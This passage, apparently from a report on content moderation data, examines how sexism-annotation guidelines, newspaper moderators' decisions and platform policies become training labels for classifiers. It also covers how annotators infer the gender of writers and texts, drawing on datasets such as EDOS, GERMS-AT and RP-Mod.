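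The rule is harder to write when someone insults a man with a word for a woman. EDOS has a category for the casual use of words such as "bitch" where the writer isn't attacking women, and it counts these comments as sexist. They make up 637 of the 3,398 sexist comments in the training set. Without them, the share of comments labeled sexist in that set would have fallen from 24% to about 20%. Guest and colleagues also accept that misogynistic attacks can target men, and they recorded the target's gender separately. Two of the 35 attacks they found were on men.

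Women sometimes use these words about themselves or their friends. The EDOS wording makes no exception for this use, and the annotators could hardly have applied one because they had no information about who had written a comment. Zhang and colleagues describe a French message whose writer complains that a man took her for "une go facile", African French slang for a promiscuous woman. She was reclaiming the phrase, and the message does not count as violence in their dataset, but models trained on it flagged the message anyway.

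Guideline writers also disagree on whether transphobia is a form of sexism. In *MuSeD*, a dataset of Spanish-language videos, De Grazia, Pastells and colleagues (2025) count it as sexism, including criticism of the idea that people can choose a gender other than the one assigned at birth. Koch and colleagues' guidelines label "Trans women are fake" as negative and "Trans women deserve rights" as positive. The Danish codebook places abuse of LGBT people under "others", along with sexism against men. The EDOS definition covers abuse of women for their gender combined with another part of their identity. It gives Black women and Muslim women as examples but doesn't mention trans women, so an annotator might have to decide whether they are included.

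### Compliments, jokes and reports of sexism

Most of the six guidelines count patronising praise as sexist. Koch and colleagues are the most explicit. They always label benevolent sexism as negative, along with any comment that mixes positive and negative remarks about gender, such as "Women are strong, but emotional". The Swedish definition includes feeling a need to "protect" women. Zhang and colleagues list "Women should be cherished like flowers" as covert hostility, and EDOS has a nearly identical example about delicate flowers. Guest and colleagues have no category for compliments, but they count content that treats women like children as derogation, so their annotators would have had to decide whether calling women delicate belittles them.

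Even if guidelines say that benevolent sexism always counts as sexism, annotators still have to recognise it. Koch and colleagues class "Slay queen!" as positive, but their Nigerian annotators disagreed about phrases such as *nwanyi oma*, Igbo for "good woman", which can be a description, a compliment or a judgement about how women should behave. Of the comments that a majority of annotators in Nigeria considered gender-related, 18.9% had no majority label of negative, positive or neutral, compared with 3.1% in Kenya and 1.0% in India under the same guidelines. With three annotators per country, it's impossible to tell whether the Nigerian comments were more ambiguous or these particular annotators were more likely to disagree.

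Guideline writers have to decide whether the intention behind a joke matters. Koch and colleagues told annotators to judge a comment by its effect, not its writer's intention, so sarcasm that reinforces a harmful stereotype counts as negative. The Swedish definition also covers unintentional misogyny. Kirk and colleagues chose not to sort sexism by motive or effect, because readers can rarely tell what a writer intended and the same remark harms people differently. They put most sexist jokes in their category for stereotypes.

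The Danish rule is broader. If a post is ambiguous because of irony or sarcasm, and its topic fits one of the other criteria for abuse, it counts as abusive. Some posts that make fun of sexism will therefore count as abusive. One case the Danish annotators found difficult was "Haha! Companies in Denmark: We will never hire a woman again ...", which could be a sexist joke or a joke about sexist employers.

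Women who describe sexism often have to repeat it, so De Grazia and colleagues require annotators to label a report or condemnation of a sexist experience as non-sexist. A French sexism dataset, by contrast, included counter-speech, meaning comments that challenge sexism, among its positive examples, so Zhang and colleagues left it out of their comparison. Under the Danish codebook, annotators label a post that only quotes someone as abusive but not aimed at anyone if the quotation contains profanity. If a woman posted, without comment, an obscene insult she had received, her post would get that label, and a filter trained on such labels might remove her evidence of abuse along with abusive posts.

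### Missing context

In most of these projects, the annotators saw each comment on its own. The Swedish experts complained that this made subtle misogyny hard to detect. Two of the EDOS researchers later re-examined 100 test comments on which the ten best competing systems had all contradicted the stored label. They concluded that 24 of the stored labels were wrong, and that nine of those 24 comments could have been labeled either way depending on the context or a slightly different reading of the guidelines. Criticism of an individual woman was a common problem because, without the rest of the conversation, annotators couldn't tell whether the writer objected to what she had done or was using her to make a point about women.

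Guest and colleagues gave their annotators the whole conversation, so the annotators could recognise that a remark about "tiny brains" was about women even though it didn't mention them. But the classifier trained on these labels read one comment at a time and missed remarks of this kind. Context probably makes the labels more accurate, but some of them then can't be predicted from the comment alone.

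### One comment under three guidelines

A commenter might write under a film clip, "That ending nearly got me, but I took it like a man." The comment insults nobody and mentions no women.

An annotator using the guidelines by Guest and colleagues would look for abuse of women or a related group, such as feminists. The comment contains none, so the annotator would not label it misogynistic.

Koch and colleagues first ask whether the comment refers to gender. It does, because their list includes stereotyped masculinity. They then ask how the comment treats gender. It counts as negative because their negative category includes restrictive ideas of masculinity, such as "Be a real man and stop crying." Their Nigerian annotators gave the negative label to a real comment by someone who had almost cried at a film but wrote that a hard man doesn't cry.

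The Danish codebook defines sexism as typically against women and classes sexism against men under "others", which suggests that the comment isn't misogynistic. But one of its examples of benevolent sexism is the Danish for "Take it like a man", so an annotator who relies on the definition could easily reach a different answer from one who relies on the examples.

Now change the ending to "but I didn't cry like a girl":

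| Guidelines | "I took it like a man" | "I didn't cry like a girl" |
|---|---|---|
| Guest and colleagues | Not misogynistic | Misogynistic: suggests that women lack emotional control |
| Zeinert and colleagues | Unclear: the definition and the example conflict | Misogynistic: the codebook has a similar example about whining like a little girl |
| Koch and colleagues | Negative | Negative |

The writer's attitude is much the same in both versions of the comment. The three guidelines lead to the same label when the comment belittles girls, but to different labels when the stereotype is only about men.

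### How guidelines change during labelling

In *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* (2016), the source of one of the field's best-known datasets, Waseem and Hovy labelled about 17,000 tweets for sexism and racism using an eleven-point list, and a third person reviewed their labels. According to Guest and colleagues, 85% of the disagreements were about sexism, which they take as evidence that even experienced annotators find sexism difficult to label. The figure also depends on how many of the tweets might be sexist, so it doesn't prove that sexism is harder to judge than racism.

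Those early decisions carried over into later data. In 2017 Jha and Mamidi set out to separate hostile from benevolent sexism. Guest and colleagues report that Jha and Mamidi classed every tweet with the old "sexist" label as hostile and all the others as not sexist, then added newly collected examples of benevolent sexism. Any patronising compliment that the 2016 reviewers had not labelled sexist would have stayed in the new dataset, labelled not sexist.

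More recent projects have used disagreements to improve the guidelines. Zeinert and colleagues held weekly meetings with an outside facilitator. They added explanations of Danish hashtags, wrote rules for difficult cases, and dropped a category called "derailing" because they found no posts that fitted it. Raw agreement rose over the rounds to about 71%, although Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was only 0.54 for the decision about misogyny. The better guidelines may not fully explain the rise, since the annotators were also learning how their colleagues thought. Most annotators said afterwards that they had consulted the guidelines mainly when unsure.

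Guest and colleagues also settled disagreements in weekly meetings, but the researcher who had developed the categories ran them. Her job included making sure that the final labels matched the categories. The meetings had the greatest effect on the counter-speech label, which annotators had originally applied to 149 comments and posts. Only ten kept it. The definition required a response to an earlier misogynistic remark, and many of the rejected comments and posts presumably supported women without responding to one.

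Zhang and colleagues explain unusually clearly how one of their rules changed. They met with their annotators after each of the first two batches, which together contained 567 of the 3,022 messages. In these discussions, they found that their definition of gendered content didn't properly cover messages that insult men with slurs for women. The group decided that such messages are gendered but usually not gender-based violence, because the target doesn't belong to a disadvantaged gender. This is close to the opposite of the EDOS rule. The group made an exception for slurs so extreme that they would probably distress women who read them.

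The annotators then relabelled earlier messages under the revised guidelines, and the team kept the newest labels. Otherwise some labels would have followed the old rule and others the new one, with nothing to show which. Annotators still disagreed after the revision. Krippendorff's alpha for whether a message was gendered was 0.66 in French, 0.55 in Swahili and 0.40 in Arabic. The exception also requires annotators to guess how other readers would feel.

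### Experiments on the instructions themselves

Meetings change the annotators as well as the guidelines, so they can't show how much the wording matters. Röttger and colleagues ran a better test, giving similar people different instructions for labeling hate speech. Annotators with detailed guidelines agreed with each other much more than those who had a short definition or gave their own opinion.

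The layout of an annotation task can also affect the labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern and colleagues randomly assigned annotators to five versions of a task about hate speech and offensive language, which differed in the arrangement and order of the questions. The share of tweets that annotators labelled as hateful or offensive varied between the versions, and so did the predictions of models trained on those labels.

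In *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2023), Parmar and colleagues studied 14 datasets for which crowd workers had written test questions. They found that the workers often imitated patterns in the examples in their instructions. Labelling comments is a different task from writing questions, but an annotator whose guidelines contain only blatant examples of sexism might look for more of the same and overlook the delicate-flowers comment.

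None of these three experiments measured labels about gender separately, so they don't show how much a guideline's wording changes what annotators call sexist.

A pilot test by Kirk and colleagues is more relevant, though it compared groups of annotators rather than sets of instructions. They used 200 comments whose correct labels they had already decided, 57 of them sexist. The crowd workers' majority vote was right for 96% of the sexist comments but only 4% of the others, so it must have labelled about 192 of the 200 comments sexist. The majority vote of the 19 trained women was right for 96% of all the comments. When choosing among the 11 types of sexism, the trained group was right 72% of the time and the crowd workers 14%.

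This is weaker evidence that training and detailed guidelines help than it looks. The trained annotators had already labelled hate speech, and they had to pass a screening test on what appears to be the same set of 200 comments, so their high score was partly a condition of being hired. The crowd workers' result is suspiciously extreme. When other crowd workers later relabelled part of EDOS, their majority vote called only about a third of the comments sexist, so something in the pilot's design may have pushed the pilot workers towards their answer.

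### Whose definition is it?

A critic could say that strict guidelines impose the researchers' politics on the annotators, and then on every model trained with their labels. The Swedish and Danish definitions partly support this objection. Kukk and colleagues count thinking that equality and feminism have gone too far as misogyny. Zeinert and colleagues include neosexism, which covers denying that women face discrimination, resenting complaints about it, and resenting "special" favours for women. About 1,300 of their roughly 2,000 misogynistic posts are in this category.

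One of the codebook's examples is a question about whether any research shows that maternity leave is the reason mothers miss out on promotions. Someone might ask this to dismiss the problem or because they want to know. An annotator who considers it a fair question still has to follow the codebook, and a filter trained on the resulting labels could classify part of an ordinary political argument as misogyny.

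Zeinert and colleagues justify a separate label for neosexism by citing psychological research on people who support women's rights in general but hold subtle sexist beliefs. They argue that without the label, this kind of sexism may go unnoticed. They don't count a post as neosexism if it only points out a disadvantage men face, such as the number of men who die as soldiers.

Vaguer guidelines would still let politics into the labels. Without a definition, an annotator deciding whether the question about maternity leave was misogynistic would rely on her own view of feminism. The label would then depend on who saw the post, and nobody could later find out which view it reflected. With a written definition, outsiders can at least see what the researchers decided and argue with it.

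Developers can sometimes reverse a guideline's decision about what counts as sexist, but only if the dataset has more than a yes-or-no label. The Danish data labels neosexism separately, so a developer who rejects that category can remove those posts and keep the other 700 or so. The Swedish dataset has a separate label for anti-feminism, so developers can remove those posts too.

This is a good argument for precise guidelines, but not for any particular definition of sexism. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers trained on EDOS will reflect the values of the people who wrote and applied the guidelines, and that others may legitimately define sexism differently. A team building a filter still has to choose a definition, and should be ready to defend it to the people whose comments the filter removes.

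## How moderators' rules become training labels

Newspapers and social media platforms can train a filter for sexism without first inventing a definition, because their moderators already apply house rules to comments every day. A model trained on the moderators' judgements learns the house rules as its definition of sexism, including any parts that the developer never examined.

### One newspaper's policy in a dataset

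Readers of the Austrian newspaper Der Standard post between 20,000 and 50,000 comments a day. A survey by the newspaper found that only a third of its forum participants were women, and that sexist comments were an important reason women stayed away. *GERMS-AT* (Krenn, Petrak and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of 7,995 comments built to help the moderators find sexist comments early. Seven of the newspaper's moderators and one linguist labelled the comments.

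The guidelines drew on the newspaper's forum rules and gender policy, the moderators' experience, and earlier lists of types of sexism. Krenn and colleagues did not offer them as a general definition of sexism. Many of the rules would fit in any of the guidelines discussed earlier, such as those on stereotypes, sexual remarks and excuses for harassment. Others take a side in political arguments:

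- **Abortion:** A comment is sexist if it equates abortion with murder or denies a woman's right to decide.
- **Gender-sensitive German:** Many German words for people have a masculine and a feminine form, and some writers use spellings that include both. Disparaging this practice counts as sexist, for example by writing "GrünInnen" for the Green party, whose name has no masculine form to correct.
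- **Unequal pay:** It is sexist to explain the pay gap by saying that women choose part-time work or the wrong degrees.
- **"Whataboutism":** This rule covers replies such as the claim that men are much more likely to suffer violence.

*GERMS-AT Annotation Guidelines*, by Krenn, Petrak and colleagues, gives the full rules, with real comments as examples. One commenter lists the percentage of women among students of various subjects, from 8% in electrical engineering to 100% in gender studies, and advises people to study something sensible. The comment counts as sexist under these rules whether or not the percentages are right.

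The guidelines also justify the rule on abortion by reasoning that a commenter who calls abortion murder accuses the woman of a crime, and presumably wouldn't accuse a man of it because he doesn't carry the child. An opponent of abortion could reply that the accusation is about the foetus, not the woman's sex. A newspaper can settle that argument for its own forum, but a developer who trains on the dataset adopts the newspaper's answer. The Danish dataset has a separate label for neosexism, but GERMS-AT records how sexist each annotator found a comment and not which rule it broke. A developer who wanted to drop the rule on abortion would therefore have to read the comments to find the ones it affected.

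Some of the rules depend on information that the annotators didn't have. Under one rule, a man is being sexist if he judges what counts as sexual harassment of women. But the researchers had removed user names and all links to the article and discussion to protect the commenters' privacy, so an annotator could only guess whether the commenter was a man.

The moderators could partly make up for the missing context with experience. Under the guidelines, they were not to explain away a sexist meaning that was obvious from their moderating experience, but they were also not to imagine one, and they were to be especially careful after reading several sexist comments in a row. They were to label "we definitely have a dashing Minister of Justice" as sexist, because the minister's looks were irrelevant to reporting about her as a minister. "They must be really pretty" was not sexist, because the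 German pronoun might not refer to women.

Unlike EDOS, the dataset also counts sexism against men. To judge a comment about men, annotators had to imagine it was about women and apply the other rules. One commenter wrote that dead men were the best thing that could happen to a society, which counts as sexist because the same remark about women would.

### A fixed rule and a personal score

Annotators used the rules only to decide whether a comment was sexist. If it was, each annotator scored it from 1 (mild) to 4 (extreme) by how uncomfortable it made them feel. All other comments received a 0. Krenn and colleagues deliberately combined a prescriptive first decision with a descriptive second one.

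Krippendorff's alpha was 0.60 for the choice between sexist and not sexist. For all five labels, it was 0.38 when Krenn and colleagues treated the labels as unrelated categories and 0.64 when they took the labels' order into account.

That last figure might suggest that the annotators largely agreed on how bad the sexist comments were. The paper's breakdown of how pairs of annotators labelled the same comment suggests otherwise:

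| Labels from a pair of annotators | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both "not sexist" | 52% |
| One "sexist", one "not sexist" | 17% |
| Both "sexist", same score | 13% |
| Both "sexist", scores one point apart | 15% |
| Both "sexist", scores further apart | 3% |

When both annotators found a comment sexist, their scores differed by at most one point in 89% of cases. But most scores were 2 or 3, so annotators who assigned the same mix of scores at random would have come that close about 77% of the time. Much of the 0.64 must therefore come from agreement on whether a comment was sexist at all.

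Low agreement on the scores is acceptable because nobody can be wrong about how uncomfortable they feel. Disagreement over whether a comment breaks a written rule is harder to accept, but Krenn and colleagues declined to choose a final label for any comment. They argue that some disagreements are mistakes but others reflect personal opinion, and that it would be wrong to assume every comment has a single correct answer. The newspaper's policy seems to have left its moderators considerable room for judgement.

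The researchers also read the 100 comments on which groups of three annotators disagreed most. In 73 of them, two annotators found the comment sexist and the third did not. In another 18, one annotator chose "extreme" and the other two chose "not sexist". Many of these comments were about women's looks, sex or prostitution, or belittled women's abilities.

### The classifier that alerts moderators

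A classifier normally needs one answer for each comment, so Krenn and colleagues tried two ways of combining the labels. They kept either the most frequent label or the highest label any annotator gave, so that a doubtful comment would count as sexist. The best classifiers scored 0.74 with the first method and 0.73 with the second, on the same 0-to-1 measure that the EDOS team used. Pairs of annotators scored 0.81 when compared with each other, so the classifiers came fairly close to human consistency.

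The moderators needed to know which discussions to look at first, as well as which comments. *Misogyny classification of German newspaper forum comments* reports a small test of whether a classifier trained on the first 6,600 comments could help with this. The moderators picked three forums in which they had seen many misogynist comments and three in which they had not. The classifier flagged 17% to 27% of the comments in the first three and 1% to 7% in the others. This was a fairly easy test, though, because the moderators had chosen clear cases.

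The classifier also flagged many harmless comments, often on topics that misogynist commenters tend to raise. It had probably learned in part to recognise the topics themselves. If so, someone defending equal pay could trigger an alert, as could someone mocking it. Moderators can ignore a false alert, and Krenn and colleagues insist that their decision should take priority over the model's. The same mistake would do more harm in a filter that deleted comments automatically.

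GERMS-AT is therefore a documented case of moderators' judgements becoming training data, but for a moderation tool. The Austrian research institute behind it also lets anyone download the comments and labels under a non-commercial licence (OFAI, *GerMS-AT Dataset*, 2024). Other developers could use them to train or filter a chatbot, but none of the papers about the dataset reports that anyone has.

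### Did male and female moderators differ?

The institute used the dataset for GermEval 2024, a competition in which research teams tried to predict the annotators' labels. *GermEval2024 Shared Task* (Gross, Petrak and colleagues, 2024) describes the version the teams received. It had labels from three men and seven women, and seven of the ten were moderators. Agreement was almost the same as before, with an alpha of 0.64 for the ordered scale and 0.59 for the choice between sexist and not sexist.

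Gross and colleagues found that some annotators gave higher scores than others, and that the differences were statistically significant. They did not compare the men with the women, and neither did any of the five papers by competing teams, although some of those teams trained a separate model for each annotator. Venhoff's *Human Label Variation of Sexism in German Language News Forums* announced a study of why some of these annotators resembled each other more than others, but contains no results.

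Krenn and colleagues recorded the gender that each annotator identified with, so the men's and women's scores could be compared, but the result would show little about men and women in general. There were only three men, so one unusually strict or lenient man could change the result. All three also appear to have been moderators, while three of the seven women were language researchers or had other experience of annotation. Any gap between the men's and women's scores could therefore come from their jobs.

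Annotators could differ widely in any case. One of the team papers, *Detecting Sexism in German Online Newspaper Comments with Open-Source Text Embeddings* (Bremm, Blaneck and colleagues, 2024), includes a vulgar comment about nuns that all ten annotators labelled. One chose 0, one chose 2, five chose 3 and three chose 4.

The competition data also reflect the moderators' work less closely than the original dataset did. Most comments went from three labels to five, and two new annotators probably supplied nearly all the extra labels. Neither seems to have been a moderator, so at least two of the five labels on a typical comment probably came from people who followed the newspaper's written rules but couldn't draw on the experience that the guidelines told moderators to use.

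Geiss and Zarcone (2024), in *THAugs at GermEval 2024*, tested whether labels made under other rules would help a model predict these ones. When they first trained a multilingual model on the Danish misogyny dataset, its average score rose only from 56.8 to 57.7 out of 100. When they trained a German model on the comments from a German hate speech dataset that most resembled sexist ones, its score fell slightly, from 58.3 to 57.8. The Danish result could be due to the change of language, but the German one fits the idea that a general hate speech label is a poor substitute for a newspaper's own definition of sexism.

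### Moderators and crowd workers on the same comments

Der Standard's moderators labelled old comments for a research project, while the German newspaper Rheinische Post supplied decisions its moderators had made in their normal work. *RP-Mod & RP-Crowd*, by Assenmacher, Niemann and colleagues, uses comments that the newspaper's readers posted between November 2018 and June 2020. A moderator had checked each comment before it could appear. The dataset contains all 7,141 blocked comments of up to 500 characters and a random sample of published ones, 85,000 in total.

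They then asked crowd workers whether each comment should be published. Five people judged every comment, and anyone who rejected one had to give at least one reason from a list that included sexism, racism, threats and insults. The paper's counts make it possible to compare the moderators' decisions with the crowd's majority vote:

| | Crowd majority rejected | Crowd majority accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
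| Moderators blocked | 1,516 | 5,625 | 7,141 |
| Moderators published | 3,000 | 74,859 | 77,859 |
| Total | 4,516 | 80,484 | 85,000 |

The moderators and the crowd gave the same answer for 90% of comments, but mostly because both accepted the great majority. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.21. The crowd would have published nearly four-fifths of the comments that the moderators blocked, and none of the five workers objected to 2,507 of those. The moderators had published two-thirds of the comments that the crowd's majority rejected, and had blocked only about half of the 419 comments that all five workers rejected.

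A developer who trained a filter on the moderators' decisions would therefore get a very different filter from one who used the crowd's votes. The table doesn't show which would be better. The crowd workers agreed so little with one another (alpha of 0.19) that their majority vote isn't a reliable standard for judging the moderators. The moderators may also have known things that aren't in the text, as Assenmacher and colleagues mention that moderators often know which users to watch.

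Such knowledge could explain why the moderators' decisions were harder for models to predict. The researchers measured how often a model gave a randomly chosen rejected comment a higher score than a randomly chosen accepted one. Random guessing would score 50%. The best model reached 91% on the crowd's majority votes but 79% on the moderators' decisions. If a moderator blocks a mild remark because its author has been harassing someone all week, the training file contains only the mild remark and the word "rejected". A model can't learn the real reason from that and may infer a false one. The crowd's rejections may also have been easier to predict because they included more blatant abuse.

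A model trained on one newspaper's decisions also predicted another's poorly. Assenmacher and colleagues trained it on an older and much smaller set of comments from Der Standard, and it did little better than guessing when tested on the decisions of the Rheinische Post's moderators. Differences between the newspapers' rules are one possible cause, but the model also had only about 1,000 usable examples to learn from.

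All these results concern abuse in general. The moderators' data don't include reasons, so a blocked comment could have been sexist, insulting or an advertisement. The crowd workers did give reasons, but Krenn and colleagues counted only 1,530 comments (1.8%) that at least one of the five workers had marked as sexist. GERMS-AT, for which the researchers had searched for sexism, has 3,596 comments (45%) that at least one annotator found sexist. The comparison in the table therefore provides almost no evidence about whether moderators and the public disagree on sexism.

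The 603 crowd workers were almost evenly divided between women and men. The median woman rejected 10% of the comments she saw and the median man 8%. Differences between women and men were also small in other studies of general toxicity.

The researchers trained classifiers on these decisions and published the dataset, so the use of the decisions as training data is documented, as it is for GERMS-AT. They advise developers to use the dataset only for tools that support human decisions or automatically approve comments, not for tools that automatically block them.

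### Platform rules that require a judgement about gender

Moderators sometimes have to judge a person's gender to apply a platform's rules. Meta's nudity policy for Facebook and Instagram banned images of female nipples, with exceptions such as breastfeeding, but allowed male ones. A moderator who saw a bare chest therefore had to decide whether it was a woman's.

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, examined this rule in *Gender identity and nudity* (2023). A couple in the United States who identify as transgender and non-binary had posted two pictures of themselves on Instagram, bare-chested but with their nipples covered. The captions discussed transgender healthcare and asked for donations towards chest surgery for one of them. Automated systems and users flagged the posts, and Meta removed both under its rule against sexual solicitation. After the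 Board took up the case, Meta concluded that the removals were errors and restored the posts.

The Board overturned the removals and criticised the nudity policy. It found that the policy was based on the assumption that every body is either male or female, and that it was unclear how the rules applied to transgender, non-binary and intersex people. Reviewers had to judge a stranger's sex and gender quickly and subjectively, which the Board considered impractical on such a large scale. A removal under this policy would be recorded as a nudity violation, but it would also reflect a reviewer's unstated guess that the person in the image was a woman.

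In January 2025 Meta changed what its moderators should count as hateful. Its revised policy on hateful conduct still banned many attacks based on sex, gender identity and sexual orientation, but users could now call people mentally ill or abnormal because of their gender or sexual orientation. Meta justified this exception by citing political and religious debate. Users could also argue that some jobs in the military, the police and teaching should be limited to one gender. Meta deleted a line that specifically banned comparing women to household objects or property.

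Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes*, which announced the change, that the old rules had stifled legitimate political debate. He wrote that people should be able to say on Meta's platforms what they could say on television or in Congress. Der Standard's policy is based on the concern that some legal comments drive women out of the discussion. The two approaches can produce opposite labels. Claiming that women are too weak for certain jobs is sexist under Der Standard's rules, but Meta's new policy would probably allow a user to make that claim when arguing that women should be kept out of the army.

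Meta has said in general terms that its detection systems learn from reviewers' decisions, so rulings under the nudity rule and the 2025 change could well have trained its moderation classifiers. But Meta has not published a dataset of these rulings, and there is no public evidence of what it did with the ones described here. Neither policy is a documented source of training data for a language model.

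### Why removal records make biased labels

Removal records are appealing as training data because they are plentiful and sites already produce them. Assenmacher and colleagues list several collections from news sites, each with millions of comments labelled by the site's own staff. In one from the Croatian site 24sata, 2.1% of 21.5 million comments count as problematic. In one from the Estonian publisher Ekspress, the share is 8.9% of 31.5 million. Estonian readers may have been ruder, but Ekspress may also have had stricter rules or more moderators, and we can't tell which from the totals.

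The most serious problem is that a comment may have stayed online because nobody looked at it. Suppose a forum receives 10,000 comments, of which 500 break its rule on sexism. Readers report 200 of the 500, and the moderators remove 150 of those. The 9,850 comments still online then include 350 that broke the rule. If a developer treats every comment that stayed up as acceptable, 70% of the sexist comments in the training data will be mislabelled. Testing the classifier on the same records wouldn't reveal the problem, because letting those comments through would count as correct.

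The missing cases aren't random either. Readers can easily recognise and report a slur, but many would pass over the comment about delicate flowers. Readers may also report some groups more than others. Hostile readers might report transgender users' posts, for example. A classifier trained on the resulting labels would learn what readers chose to report as well as what the rules forbid.

The changes Meta announced in 2025 probably made this problem worse in its own records. Kaplan wrote that the company would stop searching automatically for less serious violations and would wait for someone to report them. After that, a sexist post could remain online because the new rules allowed it, because a reviewer had misjudged it, or because nobody had reported it.

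Rule changes also create contradictory labels. A post calling gay people mentally ill could appear in the records as removed in 2024 and as permitted in 2025. A model trained on both years without the dates would treat the conflict as noise, although each moderator had applied the rules correctly. Similarly, if a developer had copied the records before Meta restored the couple's two pictures, the copy would still label the pictures as sexual solicitation.

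Researchers can reduce these problems by having people read the comments again, as Krenn and colleagues did. They also added randomly chosen comments to those that readers had reported. But many of the comments in their dataset still came from reports, or from forums that the moderators already considered sexist, which creates the opposite bias. Gross and colleagues warn that sexist comments are far more common in the dataset than in the newspaper's forums, so a classifier trained on it may apply the label too often.

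The Rheinische Post checked every comment before publication, so developers can be sure that someone looked at each one. To interpret a decision, they would also need to know when the moderator made it and which rule the comment broke, but the published version of RP-Mod includes neither.

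## How annotators assign a gender to people and texts

Meta's reviewers had to judge a stranger's sex from a photograph. Annotators who record the gender of a writer, or of a person mentioned in a text, usually have only words as evidence. Their labels depend on which words they rely on, so the "gender" columns in two datasets can contain quite different information.

### Where a recorded gender comes from

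| Source | What it measures | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The gender a person gave when asked, or in a profile | The form may lack the right answer, the person may not answer truthfully, or the answer may go out of date |
| Pronouns | How one text refers to someone | The writer may be mistaken or hostile, and "they" can also mean a group or someone whose gender the writer doesn't know |
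| Names | The usual gender of people with that name | Women and men share many names, and usage differs between countries |
| An annotator's guess | How the writing strikes a reader | Readers rely on stereotypes |

Self-report is the best evidence of how people identify, but it can mislead if a project uses it carelessly. In *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, Cao and Daumé (2019) reviewed research papers that mention gender and found that some researchers collect a person's old posts and assume that the person's current gender applied when they wrote them. That assumption is wrong for some people who have transitioned. Cao and Daumé also distinguish the gender that a text gives someone from the gender the person lives as. Some men who perform in drag are "she" on stage and "he" off it, so an annotator could record the pronoun correctly and still get the person's gender wrong.

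Names are convenient because software can process thousands of them. *Inclusivity in Large Language Models* (2024) used a program to assign genders to the people who wrote 3,390 scientific abstracts. The program classified 946 abstracts as written by men only, 418 by women only and 2,026 by both. There is no "unknown" group, so either the program gave every author a gender or the researchers left out the abstracts it couldn't classify. They then compared men's and women's writing using the single-gender abstracts, where any author the program had misclassified would have been counted under the wrong gender.

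### Guessing from tweets

In *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard*, Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues (2014) used an online game to test how well people can guess a writer's gender from style and topic. Players saw 20 to 40 tweets by one of 200 Dutch Twitter users and guessed whether the user was male or female. The researchers analysed almost 42,000 guesses, about 210 for each user.

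The majority guess was right for 168 of the 200 users, or 84%. Players who made at least seven guesses were right 71% of the time on average, so a single annotator's label would be less reliable than the vote of a large crowd.

Most players guessed the wrong gender for 16 of the men and 16 of the women. One was a 16-year-old boy who wrote "loveyou" and used hearts, and 77% of the players who saw his tweets thought he was female. He mostly talked to female friends on Twitter, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that he had adapted his style to theirs. Another was a 40-year-old woman who joked that the Dutch cabinet had fallen flat on its face, just as she had, and only 46% of players guessed that she was female. Adding more annotators wouldn't correct labels like these, because most readers make the same mistake.

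Nguyen and colleagues conclude that about 16% of Dutch Twitter users don't write in the way the crowd associates with their sex. That figure is less certain than it looks, because the "correct" answers came from other annotators, who had searched the users' tweets, profiles and pages on sites such as Facebook. The paper calls these answers biological sex, but the annotators could see only how people presented themselves online. The other 84% are therefore users for whom the crowd's guess matched the label chosen by better-informed annotators. Of the 200 users, 121 were under 20, so the result may not hold for adults.

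A later study, *Analyzing Biases in Human Perception of User Age and Gender from Text* (Flekova, Carpenter and colleagues, 2016), used self-reported gender instead. Nine crowd workers judged each of 2,607 Twitter users from 20 tweets. The majority was right for 85.8% of users and individual workers for 75.7% of their guesses, which is close to the Dutch result. Accuracy rose sharply from one vote to three, but hardly at all after five.

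The workers' stereotypes mostly matched real differences between men's and women's writing, but the workers relied on them too heavily. Men did write more about sport, and using a group of words such as "players", "teams" and "athletes" had a correlation of 0.28 with being a man. Its correlation with being taken for a man was higher, at 0.37. Workers also overestimated how strongly writing about politics and technology indicated a man, and how strongly writing about feelings, shopping and housework indicated a woman.

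Flekova and colleagues then trained two classifiers on the same tweets, one with the workers' majority guesses as labels and the other with self-reports. They tested both on thousands of other users whose self-reported gender they knew. The percentages below come from the paper's counts:

| | Men classified as women | Women classified as men |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' majority guess | 16% | 12% |
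| Classifier trained on those guesses | 21% | 13% |
| Classifier trained on self-reports | 15% | 15% |

The classifier trained on guesses picked up the workers' tendency to mistake men for women. The workers judged different users from the classifiers, so the first row isn't strictly comparable with the others. But the two classifiers differed only in their labels, so their results are good evidence that the source of a gender label changes what a model learns. Both were simple models that counted words, and the effect could be larger or smaller in a modern language model.

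### Recording only what the text supports

The closest recent counterpart to the Dutch game comes from the language-learning company Duolingo. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's annotators label short, invented texts so that the app can give each line to a suitable character. The annotators decide whether a text shows the speaker to be male or female, and can use neither label.

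The original guidelines were brief, and annotators disagreed about whether to infer a speaker's gender from the gender of their partner. Some would have labelled "My wife is smart" as male. The revised guidelines rule this out unless something else in the text supports it. When annotators relabelled part of the collection, the new English labels agreed with the old ones barely more than expected by chance, with a kappa of 0.03 for "male" and 0.04 for "female". In Japanese, the kappas were 0.91 and 1.00.

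Grammar may explain some of the difference between languages. A French speaker who writes "végétarienne" has used the feminine form, which gives annotators a clue to gender that the English "vegetarian" doesn't. But Spanish also marks gender on many adjectives, and its kappas were only 0.20 and 0.08, so the habits of the earlier annotators probably mattered more. The whole collection would also change less than these figures suggest, because the researchers chose many of the texts because a language model had contradicted their old labels.

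After the revision, only about 10% of 3,000 texts had a gender label. Gao and colleagues let annotators record that a text gave no evidence of gender, whereas Nguyen and colleagues made players choose a gender for everyone, however little the tweets revealed. For most short texts, recording that there is no evidence is more accurate than choosing a gender.

*A Cracked Mirror* (2026) prompted three language models to perform different genders in conversation and asked people what gender they perceived. Because the models have no gender, labels from a study like this can only describe the reader's impression.

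### Labels for whole documents

Some projects label the gender of a text instead of a person. To measure whether search engines favour one gender, *Towards Fair Rankings* (Mousavian, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2025) used crowd workers to label 893 passages as male, female or neutral. A passage counts as male if it is explicitly about a man, or if it has more words for men than for women. It is neutral if it treats men and women equally or mentions neither. Three workers judged each passage, with moderate agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.575), and 636 passages ended up neutral.

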